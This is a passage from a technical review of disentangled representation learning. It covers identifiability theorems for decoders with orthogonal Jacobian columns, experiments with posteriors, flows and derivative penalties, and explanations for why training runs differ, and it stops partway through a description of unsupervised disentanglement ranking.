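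They did prove that the factors are locally identifiable. If the factors are uniform on a cube, no gradual deformation of an orthogonal decoder can preserve both the data distribution and the orthogonality of the columns while changing nothing near the cube's boundary. Without the requirement of orthogonal columns, there are infinitely many such deformations. For example, one can rotate each concentric shell of a ball inside the cube by a different angle, with no rotation at the ball's surface, which leaves the uniform distribution unchanged.

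For a decoder that only rotates and stretches the cube, Buchholz and colleagues removed the restriction at the boundary. If the stretching factors are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one no gradual deformation exists. Other solutions could still exist, but no gradual change would lead to them. They conjectured that typical combinations of an orthogonal decoder and independent factors are identifiable, and left the precise statement to future work.

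Orthogonality is also more useful here than other simple restrictions. For example, decoders that preserve volume, meaning that the determinant of J is always 1, aren't even locally identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues compare them to a fluid that can be stirred without being compressed.

### Simon and colleagues' conditions

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) says that work on orthogonal columns still lacks a comprehensive account of identifiability. Simon and colleagues offer such an account in two theorems, the second of which doesn't require independent factors.

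Both theorems assume that the decoder is invertible and real-analytic, meaning that its Taylor series at each point reproduces it nearby. Its Jacobian must have orthogonal columns everywhere. There are further conditions:

- Boundary behaviour: rescale each latent so that it runs from 0 to 1. The decoder must extend smoothly to the endpoints, and every latent must still have its own effect there. Simon and colleagues allow for a rotation of the latents that leaves their distribution unchanged.
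- No purely joint variation: the directions of the columns may not change only when several latents vary together. If varying each latent separately leaves the directions unchanged to all orders, varying them jointly must too.
- For independent factors, at most one is Gaussian.
- For dependent factors, the range of each factor is bounded, and every combination of factor values can occur.

The last condition, full support, requires every combination of factor values to be possible. Altitude and temperature meet it even though they are correlated, because a heated room on a mountain combines a high altitude with a high temperature. If one factor completely determined another, some combinations would never occur and the condition would fail.

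Simon and colleagues illustrate full support with the position of a ball on a rectangular field, where every horizontal coordinate occurs with every vertical one. Distance and angle from the centre are also orthogonal coordinates, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners. Requiring full support therefore favours the horizontal and vertical coordinates, however the ball's positions are distributed.

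The proof compares two decoders f and g that generate the same data. The map between their latents has a Jacobian of the form D₁⁻¹RD₂, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is orthogonal. R describes the rotation between the two decoders' column directions. After rescaling, the map takes a cube to itself, and because it is smooth up to the boundary, it takes faces to faces and edges to edges.

Along an edge, this rules out mixing, so R can only permute the axes and flip signs, and it is constant. R is the same on all edges that meet at a corner, so its derivatives with respect to any single latent vanish there. The condition on joint variation then makes all its mixed derivatives vanish too. Since R is analytic, it is constant throughout the cube, and each latent of one decoder is a rescaled latent of the other. With independent factors, a constant rotation may remain, and the condition on Gaussian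 factors is meant to remove it, as in linear ICA.

### How much does the condition on joint variation assume?

Without the condition on joint variation, the second theorem would be false. Take data that fill a unit square, with any positive density, and let the factors be the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y. Replace the horizontal lines y = v by the gently bent curves

y = v + 0.1·cos(πx)·sin(πv)

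and replace the vertical lines by the curves that cross these at right angles. The bent curves include the top and bottom of the square and meet its other two sides at right angles, so the two families form a complete grid. If one latent selects a curve from each family, the columns are orthogonal, every combination of latent values occurs, and nothing breaks down at the boundary. Yet at the centre of the square the grid is tilted by about 17 degrees, so changing one latent changes both factors. Replacing 0.1 by any smaller positive number gives another such grid.

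The straight and bent grids have the same directions along all four sides and differ only inside. This interior difference is the purely joint variation that Simon and colleagues prohibit. They justify the prohibition by the principle of independent mechanisms, since an effect that appears only when two factors vary together would belong to neither factor.

As stated, though, the condition compares two decoders without determining which is right. A class containing only the bent grid and its rescalings also satisfies it. Simon and colleagues argue that the condition amounts to one on each model separately, but applying the theorem still requires choosing a class of decoders that contains the true one and excludes bent versions of it. A VAE's penalty for non-orthogonal columns doesn't exclude them, since it is zero for both grids.

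If the data are uniform on a rectangle and the two latents must be independent, a bent grid also has to reproduce the uniform density. Buchholz and colleagues' result for stretched cubes shows that, for almost all side lengths, no gradual bending can do so. Simon and colleagues describe orthogonality rather than independence as the fundamental property behind disentanglement, but in this example orthogonality and full support leave infinitely many grids, and independence removes the continuous family.

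*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) shows that dependent factors can be identified under stronger restrictions on their effects. In the simplest case, each factor changes a separate set of pixels. Every term in the dot product of two Jacobian columns is then zero, whereas orthogonality only requires the terms to sum to zero. A latent that mixed two factors would change pixels from both sets, so it would overlap with some other latent. This condition suits separate objects in a scene, but not the size and position of one square, which both change the pixels along its edges.

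### Where the results conflict

The theorems treat the two recurring examples differently.

| Result | What excludes the radius and angle of two normals | Size and position of a square |
|---|---|---|
| Horan and colleagues, local isometry | The angle's column grows with the radius | Excluded |
| Allen, C1 and C2 | The same, by C2 | Excluded |
| Buchholz and colleagues, conformal maps | Conditions on the factors: bounded, or at most one Gaussian | Allowed |
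| Simon and colleagues, orthogonal columns | At radius zero the angle has no effect | Allowed if size stays above zero |

If we use log r instead of r as a latent, both columns have length r, so the radius-and-angle decoder is conformal and meets the restriction in the theorem for conformal maps. The theorem still doesn't apply to this example because of how the factors are distributed.

Allen seems to contradict Simon and colleagues about whether orthogonal columns need C2, mostly because they set out to prove different things. C2 is necessary for a density that splits into independent factors measured by distance along the surface. Simon and colleagues ask only that each latent match one factor up to rescaling, which is closer to what MIG and DCI measure. That doesn't require C2, though their proof does need the condition on joint variation.

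Allen also cites Buchholz and colleagues as having proved that decoders with orthogonal columns aren't identifiable, but they proved this only for exceptional data and conjectured the opposite for typical data. Their counterexamples show that orthogonal columns alone don't guarantee identifiability. Allen adds conditions that exclude these counterexamples, as do Simon and colleagues.

Another disagreement is about Gaussian factors. Simon and colleagues require that at most one factor be Gaussian, as in linear ICA. Buchholz and colleagues point out that this condition isn't enough for general orthogonal decoders, because the decoder can turn any continuous factor into a normal variable while keeping its Jacobian's columns orthogonal. Two uniform factors meet the condition, but the decoder can turn them into two standard normals, whose axes are arbitrary. Only the boundary condition in Simon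 and colleagues' theorem rules out this example, since the data go to infinity as the factors approach 0 or 1.

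## Experiments that impose or remove orthogonality (2019–2026)

The theorems on orthogonal columns describe which factors a suitable model could recover. To find out whether orthogonality makes VAEs disentangle, researchers have to change it and measure the effect. Rolínek and colleagues did so in 2019 by allowing covariances in the posterior. Other experiments have replaced the diagonal posterior in different ways, or added a penalty on the decoder's derivatives to models that otherwise have no preferred axes.

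### Correlated noise in the code

Yang, Bi and colleagues replaced the independent noise in the code with noise that has a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of latents (*Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, 2019). This adds no parameters and changes the divergence from the prior only by a constant. They trained an ordinary VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE on dSprites, SmallNORB and Cars3D, with ten runs per model.

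With ten latents, MIG fell for all three methods on all three data sets. With 20 latents, it fell in every case except the ordinary VAE on Cars3D, where it was already low. On dSprites, the reconstruction error and total correlation of the ordinary VAE and FactorVAE barely changed, so neither blurrier images nor more dependent latents can explain their lower scores. The lower scores of β-TCVAE are harder to interpret because its reconstructions got worse and its total correlation fell.

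However, the correlated noise in this experiment not only removed the preference for orthogonal columns but also made the objective favour a particular kind of non-orthogonal decoder, whereas a full posterior favours none. When the noise is small, the exact posterior covariance is proportional to the inverse of JᵀJ, so ten latents have posterior correlations of 0.9 with one another only if every pair of columns meets at about 96 degrees. Each pair is nearly orthogonal, but if the columns are equally long, moving all ten latents together changes the image only about a ninth as much as it would with orthogonal columns.

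### A flow in place of the diagonal posterior

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a more complicated one whose density we can still compute. Simon and colleagues used a flow as the posterior of a β-VAE and changed nothing else in the architecture or training procedure. A flow can represent dependence between latents, so non-orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian should incur little penalty. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

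| Data set | Score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | MIG | 0.107 ± 0.071 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
| dSprites | FactorVAE score | 0.652 ± 0.102 | 0.602 ± 0.100 |
| Shapes3D | MIG | 0.228 ± 0.179 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |
| Shapes3D | DCI disentanglement | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |
| Shapes3D | FactorVAE score | 0.839 ± 0.101 | 0.714 ± 0.083 |

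SAP and the BetaVAE score also fell on both data sets. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.11 for the drop in MIG on dSprites and about 0.13 to 0.57 for the drop in DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D. The drop of 0.05 in the FactorVAE score on dSprites could be due to chance.

On Shapes3D, scores also varied more between seeds with the diagonal posterior than with the flow, whose runs were almost uniformly poor. A diagonal-posterior run one standard deviation below the mean would have a DCI disentanglement of 0.23, not far above the flow's average. The diagonal posterior therefore made high scores possible but not reliable. β-TCVAE, which also has a diagonal posterior, varied just as much on Shapes3D (0.654 ± 0.303), though FactorVAE varied less (0.676 ± 0.085).

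Besides changing the covariances, a flow can represent posteriors that are skewed or have several peaks, and its extra parameters may alter training. Rolínek and colleagues' full Gaussian posterior is a cleaner comparison in this respect, and it also lowered disentanglement. Simon and colleagues report no measurements of the Jacobian in their flow experiment. The experiment is good evidence that the form of the posterior matters, but it does not show how much of the effect comes from the angles between the columns of the decoder's Jacobian.

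### Diagonal and full posteriors at different values of β

In comparing diagonal and full Gaussian posteriors on dSprites, with five runs per setting, Allen measured both derivatives and disentanglement.

Besides MIG, Allen used a new score, the axis alignment score, which is based on a table of the mutual information between every latent and every factor. To compute it, Allen added up the largest entry in each row, did the same for the columns, and divided the average of the two sums by the table's total. A perfect match scores 1. With ten latents and five factors, information spread evenly over the table would score 0.15.

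Allen measured how diagonal a matrix is by dividing each off-diagonal entry by the geometric mean of the two corresponding diagonal entries, then averaging the absolute values. For JᵀJ at a single code, this measure is the average absolute cosine of the angle between pairs of columns of J. It is 0 for the three-pixel decoder from the first section, and rotating that decoder's latents by 45 degrees raises it to 0.6.

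In the plots, the derivatives broadly became more diagonal as β and the disentanglement scores rose under the diagonal posterior, but showed no clear trend under the full posterior. JᵀJ was closer to diagonal with a diagonal posterior at β = 1 than with a full posterior at β = 1 or a diagonal posterior at β = 0.001, so a diagonal posterior was not enough without sufficient noise. The curvature term showed the same pattern less clearly.

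The diagonality measure gives unused latents as much weight as active ones, even though an unused latent's Jacobian column has almost zero length and its direction barely affects the image. If five of ten latents are active, 35 of the 45 pairs include at least one unused latent. Since β also changes the number of active latents, part of the trend could come from the unused ones.

On photographs of celebrities, the diagonal posterior produced a fairly sharp division between active and inactive latents, and more latents became active as β fell. With the full posterior, influence on the image declined gradually from one latent to the next, as expected if the model can spread one direction over several latents. At β = 4, single latents of the diagonal model changed the background shade, the orientation of the face or the lighting, while those of the full model mixed such properties more. The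 two models reconstructed images about equally well.

### Lowering β during training

A high β helps to disentangle the latents but blurs the images. Allen tested whether training needs the high value only at the start, by comparing three schedules on dSprites:

| β during training | Disentanglement | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | Best | Blurry |
| Constant at 0.001 | Poor | Good |
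| Falling exponentially from 1 to 0.001 | Good | Good |

The penalty formula may explain why this works. For the rotated three-pixel decoder with σ² = 1, the penalty is 0.20 nats at β = 1 and only 0.0002 nats at β = 0.001. Training at β = 0.001 therefore puts almost no pressure on the axes to rotate, whether the model starts there or has already aligned its axes at a higher β.

Burgess and colleagues' AnnealedVAE similarly starts with a tight limit on information and then relaxes it. Neither schedule isolates the effect of orthogonality, because a high β also makes the posteriors of different images overlap more. But the result suggests that early training largely determines which axes a model ends up with.

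### An orthogonality penalty for flows

A flow can also serve as a generative model, mapping each observation to a code and back without noise. Simon and colleagues point out that training such a model penalises dependence between the latents, just as training a VAE does. An invertible map leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence unchanged, so maximising the likelihood means minimising KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ), where q(z) is now the distribution of the codes of the data. This is the VAE's divergence without the mutual information term, so it still includes the total correlation. Ordinary flows generally don't disentangle, so a penalty on dependence is not enough.

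Simon and colleagues generated data from three, six or nine factors, which were either independent and uniform or strongly dependent. In the dependent case, they mixed in a uniform component so that every combination of values could occur. The true decoder was either conformal or a more general map whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns. For each of these 12 settings, they trained 30 flows with Gresele and colleagues' independent-mechanism contrast, which penalizes non-orthogonal Jacobian columns, and 30 without it, for a total of 720 flows.

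All the flows fitted the data about equally well. The flows with the penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether the factors were dependent or independent, but those without it consistently failed to recover them. The table shows results for six independent factors and includes two kinds of VAE for comparison.

| Model | MCC | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
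| Flow without penalty | 0.709 ± 0.049 | 0.076 ± 0.039 | 0.147 ± 0.060 | 0.975 ± 0.005 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.958 ± 0.054 | 0.614 ± 0.143 | 0.889 ± 0.135 | 0.998 ± 0.002 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.821 ± 0.087 | 0.201 ± 0.091 | 0.482 ± 0.154 | 0.959 ± 0.046 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.888 ± 0.076 | 0.328 ± 0.120 | 0.677 ± 0.167 | 0.973 ± 0.034 |

The high informativeness of the unpenalised flow means that its code contained nearly all the information about the factors but mixed the factors across latents, and the penalty separated them. This is the most direct evidence that orthogonality can select the right axes, and it comes from models that have no posterior.

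The data were also favourable, because the true columns were orthogonal by construction, so the experiment doesn't show how often that holds for images. Recovery would probably get worse as the true columns became less orthogonal, as it did in Reizinger and colleagues' earlier tests with VAEs.

The penalty alone cannot explain the success with dependent factors. The bent grids of the previous section also have orthogonal columns and full support, so a flow could have learned one without incurring any penalty. MCC would hardly reveal a gentle bend, because for points spread evenly over the square, the latents of the grid with a bend of 0.1 still correlate with the factors at about 0.98. But Simon and colleagues also compared derivatives, using the Amari distance, and that improved substantially too. If the flows did learn straight grids rather than bent ones, something else about the networks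 or their training must have made the straight ones more likely.

Some runs with the penalty still failed, particularly with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to training getting stuck with the latent region folded onto itself. To prevent this, they added a loss that keeps points near the edge of the data from leaving the expected region. This loss requires some prior knowledge of the region's shape, though they say the method can succeed without it. In this form, the penalty also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

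### Derivative penalties for image generators

Penalties that need less computation have worked on images. Researchers developed two for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator of images against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. An ordinary GAN has no encoder and no posterior, so nothing in its objective favours one rotation of Gaussian latents over another.

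*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2021) introduces OroJaR, which penalises the dot products between the output changes that different latents cause at several layers of the generator. OroJaR compares each change as a whole instead of pixel by pixel, so two latents may affect the same part of an image as long as their effects are orthogonal. Wei and colleagues report that OroJaR compares favourably with earlier methods for controlling generated images, and leave its use in VAEs to future work.

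Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, penalised second derivatives instead. For one output value x, the penalty is

Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} ( ∂²x / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ )²

and the method takes the largest such sum over all outputs. The sum is zero when the effect of each latent on x doesn't depend on the others. Computing all the second derivatives would be slow, but if v is a random vector of ones and minus ones and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the variance of vᵀHv is twice this sum. Two random vectors per step usually suffice for an estimate.

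This condition differs from orthogonality. A linear generator has no second derivatives, so the penalty is zero for every rotation of its latents, whatever the angles between the Jacobian's columns. Conversely, polar coordinates have orthogonal columns but a non-zero mixed derivative. The same is true of a blurred blob whose latents are its horizontal and vertical position, so applying the penalty directly to pixels would discourage even these two latents. Peebles and colleagues mostly applied it to intermediate layers of the generator. Allen relates the penalty to condition C2 and relates OroJaR to C1.

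Peebles and colleagues combined 50,000 photographs and 50,000 line drawings of shoes into one dataset. After they fine-tuned a GAN with the penalty, one of its 12 latents switched the output between drawings and photographs as its value crossed zero. No latent had done this before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an existing GAN often worked as well as training from scratch, so the axes a GAN had already learned could still be changed.

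They also used rendered scenes with known factors. When only an object's position along one line varied, the penalty switched off all but one of the 12 latents. With four factors, it left six active. This shrinkage is partly built into the penalty, because a latent with no effect has mixed derivatives of zero. In scenes with two objects and ten factors, the factors were not fully separated, and one latent changed the colour of both objects even though the two colours were independent.

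Most of this evidence comes from looking at generated images. Peebles and colleagues also report perceptual path length, which measures how much an image changes when the code moves slightly. This reflects the generator's smoothness, which does not change when the code is rotated.

### Sparse columns

When the columns of the decoder Jacobian are orthogonal and equal in length, they stay orthogonal under any rotation of the latent space, so orthogonality alone does not determine the rotation. Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization*, addressed this case by subtracting an L₁ penalty, γ·Σ|Jₖᵢ|, from the β-VAE objective, where the sum runs over all entries of the Jacobian. The penalty favours columns with many entries at or near zero.

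If two columns of the Jacobian have equal length and affect separate sets of pixels, rotating the latents by 45 degrees leaves the sum of squared entries unchanged but multiplies the sum of absolute values by √2. A penalty on the sum of absolute values therefore favours latents that move a square horizontally and vertically over latents that move it diagonally, whereas orthogonality alone favours neither.

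It can also favour a mixture of factors. For example, a square has sides of a pixels, and its size latent is scaled so that the columns for size and horizontal position are equally long. The absolute values in these two columns add up to 4.83a. Rotating the pair so that one latent keeps the left edge fixed and moves the other three lowers the total to 4.76a.

Rhodes and Lee tested the penalty on images of three identical black dots and on images made from four photographs of a robotic arm, tiled in a square. In the dot images, the columns for corresponding movements of different dots have the same length on average, by symmetry, so the β-VAE objective doesn't favour giving each dot its own latents. Because a latent might follow one dot in one part of latent space and another dot elsewhere, they computed MIG and modularity within small neighbourhoods of factor values and averaged the results.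 The penalty improved this local alignment, but they didn't expect it to improve disentanglement over the whole data set. It also raised the training time per model from about 45 minutes to 2.5 hours.

Matthes and colleagues later gave a theoretical justification. They prove that a model can recover the factors locally if every misaligned set of axes gives a Jacobian with more non-zero entries than the true axes do. For factors with one latent each, it is enough that each factor shares fewer than half of its pixels with the others. The square's size and position do not meet this condition, because changing the size affects every pixel that horizontal movement affects.

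Counting non-zero entries is impractical as a training objective, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute that penalises pixels that several groups of latents affect. They trained autoencoders on synthetic data with two, three or five groups and five seeds per setting. The substitute worked reliably when the groups overlapped on few pixels. As the overlap grew, more runs ended in poor local minima, even though the penalty was the same for every seed.

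## Why two runs of the same model differ (2020–2026)

If the ELBO favours one set of latent axes, every run of the same model should learn those axes. In Locatello and colleagues' study the runs did not, and the seed accounted for 41% of the variance in scores. Kumar and Poole noticed this conflict in 2020 and suggested three possible reasons: runs may end with different values of the objective, the scores may be sensitive to changes that don't mix the latents, and the data set is finite. They left the question to later work. Other researchers have since added explanations, but experiments have tested only a few of them directly.

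### Near-ties between axes

The penalty for using the wrong axes can be tiny. If two latents have orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix M = I + JᵀJ/(βσ²) is diagonal, with entries a and b. When the columns are long compared with the noise, a/b is approximately the ratio of their squared lengths.

Rotating the latents by an angle φ changes the diagonal entries to a·cos²φ + b·sin²φ and a·sin²φ + b·cos²φ. Their product is ab + (a − b)²·sin²(2φ)/4, while the determinant of M stays at ab. Substituting both into the penalty (β/2)·(Σᵢ log Mᵢᵢ − log det M) gives the cost of the rotation for one image:

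cost(φ) = (β/2) · log( 1 + (a − b)² · sin²(2φ) / (4ab) )

| a/b | Cost at 10° (nats, β = 1) | Cost at 45° (nats, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

These numbers come from the local approximation to the penalty, not from measurements of a trained network. The preference for the right axes over the diagonals fades quickly as a and b get closer, because the extra penalty for the diagonals then grows with the square of the difference between a and b. If two columns' squared lengths differ by 10%, the penalty is almost the same for both orientations.

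Rolínek and colleagues' experiment with a flat square tests this explanation directly, though only for a linear decoder. Scores varied widely between runs when the sides were equal and very little when one side was 1.5 times as long. In the second case, a 45-degree error worsens the objective by only 0.08 nats. If so small a difference brings nearly every run to the same axes, a tie must be very close to cause much variation, at least in a model this easy to train.

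In dSprites, horizontal and vertical movement seem to affect the image equally, and for an upright square the effects can be exactly equal. Other shapes don't have this symmetry. For a flat-lying ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with slightly blurred edges, vertical movement has about 2.8 times the squared effect of horizontal movement, and diagonal latents would raise the loss by 0.13 nats. If the ellipse is tilted by 45 degrees, diagonal latents give the lower loss by the same amount. dSprites contains every rotation equally often, so these differences cancel over the whole data set.

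Whether horizontal and vertical position are tied depends on how the decoder spaces the positions, which can be measured from the lengths of its Jacobian's columns. A decoder that turns the normal prior exactly into the uniform positions of dSprites moves the shape fastest when a latent is near 0. At the code (0, 1), for example, the column for horizontal position has about 2.7 times the squared length of the column for vertical position. Averaged over all codes, the formula then gives a penalty of at most about 0.31 nats for turning the latents by 45 degrees. A decoder that moves the shape at a constant rate has no such penalty, but it doesn't match the prior exactly.

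There is some evidence that β-VAEs mix horizontal and vertical position on dSprites. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) divides the information about each factor into a part that one latent holds alone, a part that several latents duplicate, and a part available only from several latents together. Rotated latents produce the third kind, because a shape's horizontal position can be computed from the sum and difference of its coordinates together, but not from either alone. In the paper's β-VAEs with β = 4, this third kind dominated for both horizontal and vertical position. In its β-TCVAE with β = 6, single latents held most of the information about position.

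The same β-VAEs also encoded size and rotation mainly in this joint form, which near-ties between the two positions can't explain. A more decisive test would compare pairs of factors within many runs of one setting. If near-ties are the main cause, runs should most often mix the pairs with the most similar column lengths, and should mix position with a much weaker factor less often.

### Training that stops too early

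The argument for preferred axes concerns the optimum, and a run may stop before reaching it. Kumar and Poole tested this on a problem small enough to plot. They generated 4,000 points in the plane by drawing two standard normal factors for each point, multiplying them by a 2-by-2 matrix with columns of lengths 2 and 1, and applying a nonlinear function such as tanh to each coordinate. The VAE's decoder had the same form but learned its own matrix.

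They trained 420 models for each choice of function, with 13 training lengths between 500 and 100,000 steps, so that some runs would get closer to the optimum than others. For every run they computed the angle between the true factors and the means of the learned latents, ignoring the order and signs of the latents, so each angle lies between −45 and 45 degrees. With a diagonal posterior, runs with a low ELBO ended at many different angles, and as the ELBO rose, the angles settled on a single solution. The same happened when they dropped the encoder and fitted a separate posterior to each point, so the encoder network was not the cause.

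The experiment is a direct test because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. Kumar and Poole drew the entries of the mixing matrix at random but, oddly, don't mention making its columns orthogonal. In the linear case, two columns of lengths 2 and 1 that meet at 60 degrees would move the best axes about 17 degrees away from the factors. This angle would settle at one value across random matrices only if the columns were orthogonal.

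They also found that gradient descent pushed the models towards particular axes independently of the objective, most noticeably when they fitted a posterior to each point. To remove this effect, they inserted a random rotation into the model's parameters at the start of each run and kept it fixed. Ordinary VAEs have no such correction, so some of the agreement between their runs could come from the optimiser.

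Training is more likely to be incomplete when a and b are nearly equal. For small angles φ, the penalty is about (β/2)·(a − b)²·φ²/(ab), so the gradient that corrects a given error is about 890 times weaker at a/b = 1.1 than at a/b = 10. The gradient is also zero at 45 degrees, where the penalty is highest, so a run that starts near that angle turns slowly at first. Allen's linear VAEs with a diagonal posterior learn slowly for a related reason.

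We can't infer much from this about how much of the variation in image models comes from stopping training early. Locatello and colleagues trained every model for 300,000 steps, but a fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee that the latent axes have stopped rotating. If the axes were still rotating when training ended, then among runs with the same settings, those with a higher ELBO should be better disentangled, and longer training should reduce the differences between runs. The explanation would fail if fully converged runs with equal ELBOs still differed as much as before.

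### Separate minima

Training runs can also converge completely but reach different solutions. In *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021) studied simulated flow through a porous material. Each example contains the pressure and two components of velocity on a 65-by-65 grid, and two independent, normally distributed parameters determine how easily fluid passes through each part of the material. The VAE had two latents and about 800,000 weights, and they used β = 1 for the final objective.

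They compared two runs that differed only in their initial weights. The final losses were about −9.50 and −9.42. In the first run each latent followed one parameter almost perfectly, and in the second run the latents mixed them. Jacobsen and Duraisamy then drew a straight line between the two sets of weights,

P(α) = (1 − α)·P₁ + α·P₂

and computed the loss and a disentanglement score at points along it. They concluded that the landscape contains many local minima of similar depth, and that each initialisation may lead to a different one. In a larger comparison, with ten runs for each of five training-set sizes, the losses changed in a regular way with the amount of data, while disentanglement ranged from nearly perfect to almost absent.

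A rise in loss along the straight line between two solutions is weak evidence that they are separate minima, because the loss can rise even between two copies of the same network whose hidden units are listed in different orders. The copies compute the same function, but a network with weights halfway between theirs generally doesn't. A curved path might connect Jacobsen and Duraisamy's two solutions without any rise in loss.

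If the second run's latents are a rotation of the first run's, we can easily construct such a path by rotating them back gradually. This means adjusting the layer that outputs the encoder's means and the first layer of the decoder, and refitting the variances at every step. According to the cost formula, the loss should fall along the whole path. That would mean the second run had not finished training, which its slightly higher loss also suggests. If the loss rose along this path too, that would be much better evidence of a barrier.

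Jacobsen and Duraisamy partly attribute the differences between runs to the normal prior, arguing that rotating the latents leaves the loss unchanged. Their calculation rotates the encoder's covariance matrix together with its means. Unless the variances are equal, this can introduce covariances between latents, which their diagonal encoder can't represent. For the models they trained, a rotation therefore generally does change the best achievable loss.

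Separate minima better explain another experiment in the same study. The two parameters came from four equal clusters at the corners of a square, and the VAE learned its prior during training instead of using a fixed normal prior. About half of 50 runs disentangled the parameters reasonably well, and in every failed run the latents were rotated by about 45 degrees. Two separate minima would produce these two groups, whereas a tie or an early stop should leave runs at many different angles. However, no run disentangled these data with the usual fixed prior, so the two groups may result from the learned prior.

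They also trained models with labels giving the correct parameter values for some of the examples. Labeling about 1% of the 512 examples was enough to produce good disentanglement consistently, and with 3% to 8% labeled, the codes were almost identical between runs. The training losses didn't change noticeably with the number of labels, so these networks could reach a disentangled solution at about the same loss as without labels.

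### A constraint on averages

A diagonal posterior encourages the columns of the decoder's Jacobian to be orthogonal only on average over each image's posterior, and it yields Allen's condition C2 only to first order and with an added assumption. It also does little to constrain the Jacobian in parts of latent space that no posterior reaches. Allen suggests that these limitations may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently, even when there is no tie and training succeeds.

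On this account, many different decoders have nearly the same ELBO, and the seed determines which one a run learns. The bent and straight grids discussed earlier are an extreme case, because the penalty is zero for both at every code.

Allen averaged the dSprites results over five runs and didn't study how they differed, so the explanation is consistent with the data but untested. One could test it by computing JᵀJ for good and bad runs of one setting, both at single codes and averaged over each posterior. If Allen is right, the averages should be about equally diagonal in both kinds of run, but the values at single codes should differ. If the averages are also far from diagonal in the bad runs, those runs violate even the weak constraint, and incomplete training is a better explanation.

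The spread between seeds doesn't settle the matter, because it need not fall steadily as the constraint favoring particular axes gets stronger. Without that constraint, nearly all runs should be poor. A moderate constraint should produce both good and bad runs, and a strong one should make nearly all of them good. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on Shapes3D, a flow posterior gave almost uniformly poor runs and a diagonal one gave mixed results, matching the first two cases.

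Roy and colleagues' β-VAE gave erratic results on dSprites and consistently good ones on Shapes3D, which fits the same pattern. But any explanation in which a stronger penalty helps, including near-ties and slow training, would predict this.

### Different numbers of latents in use

Runs can also differ in how many latents they use. If a dSprites model doesn't encode rotation, it loses that factor's contribution to MIG, which can be as much as 0.2. It loses the same amount if two latents are equally informative about rotation, because the gap between the two most informative latents is then zero. The second case would barely lower the DCI disentanglement score, since each of the two latents still encodes a single factor.

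In the linear model, this decision can be very close. With β = 1, giving a latent to a direction in which the data have variance λ raises the log-likelihood by ½·(λ/σ² − 1 − log(λ/σ²)) per example, where σ² is the noise variance. For λ = 1.1σ², the gain is only 0.002 nats. A weak factor near this threshold could easily get a latent in one run and none in another, especially if training is short. Dai and colleagues suspect that a diagonal posterior breaks up the solutions and traps training in a worse one, which would have a similar effect.

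Jacobsen and Duraisamy observed the extreme case, in which no latent variable carries any information about the input and the decoder outputs the average of the data. They interpolated between ten random initialisations and one good solution, and found a region of these collapsed minima between them. They found none along 1,000 random directions away from the good solution. Starting with β near 10⁻⁷ and raising it later usually got training past the collapsed region, but two runs with the same settings could still end on different sides of it.

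Differences in the number of active latents can't explain all the variation between runs. Zietlow and colleagues used as many latents as factors and discarded runs that left too many unused, but the MIG of their β-VAEs on the original Shapes3D images still had a standard deviation of 0.31. A cleaner test would group runs of one setting by their number of active latents and compare the spread within groups with the overall spread.

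### How much comes from the scores

Every score uses random samples, but the resulting random error explains little of the spread between runs. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than any other. Tokui and Sato trained four kinds of VAE with eight seeds each on dSprites and Shapes3D, then scored each trained model repeatedly. The variation from scoring was much smaller than the variation from training. This agrees with Locatello and colleagues' finding that rankings were fairly stable when they used 10,000 images.

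Tokui and Sato kept only the best four of the eight runs under each score for their main comparison, because unstable training would have cluttered the results. The comparison therefore shows less variation between seeds than a user of the methods would see.

A score can also be perfectly repeatable and still treat two good runs differently. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, point out that supervised scores assume one correct list of factors, so a model loses points if it describes colour in different terms from the labels. Kumar and Poole make a related point about changes to a single latent. Stretching one latent unevenly doesn't mix it with the others, but it can lower a score that relies on linear regression or on sorting values into bins. The assumption of one correct list probably matters less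 on dSprites and Shapes3D, where the list of factors is fairly natural, than it would for photographs.

### Choosing runs by their agreement

Duan and colleagues turned the differences between runs into a way of choosing among them. If the objective and the data favour one set of axes, successful runs should all find it, up to the order and signs of the latents. Unsuccessful runs should each mix the factors in their own way. A run that resembles the others is therefore probably a good one. They call the method Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), and it has four steps:

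1. Train models with several settings and several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with a number of others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. Score how well the latents of each pair match.
4. Give each model the median of its pairwise scores.

To score a pair, they encode the same images with both models and measure the similarity Rₐᵦ between latent a of one model and latent b of the other, ignoring its sign. The similarity can be a rank correlation or a weight from lasso regression, a linear method that shrinks small weights to zero. Lasso worked slightly better. The agreement of the pair is

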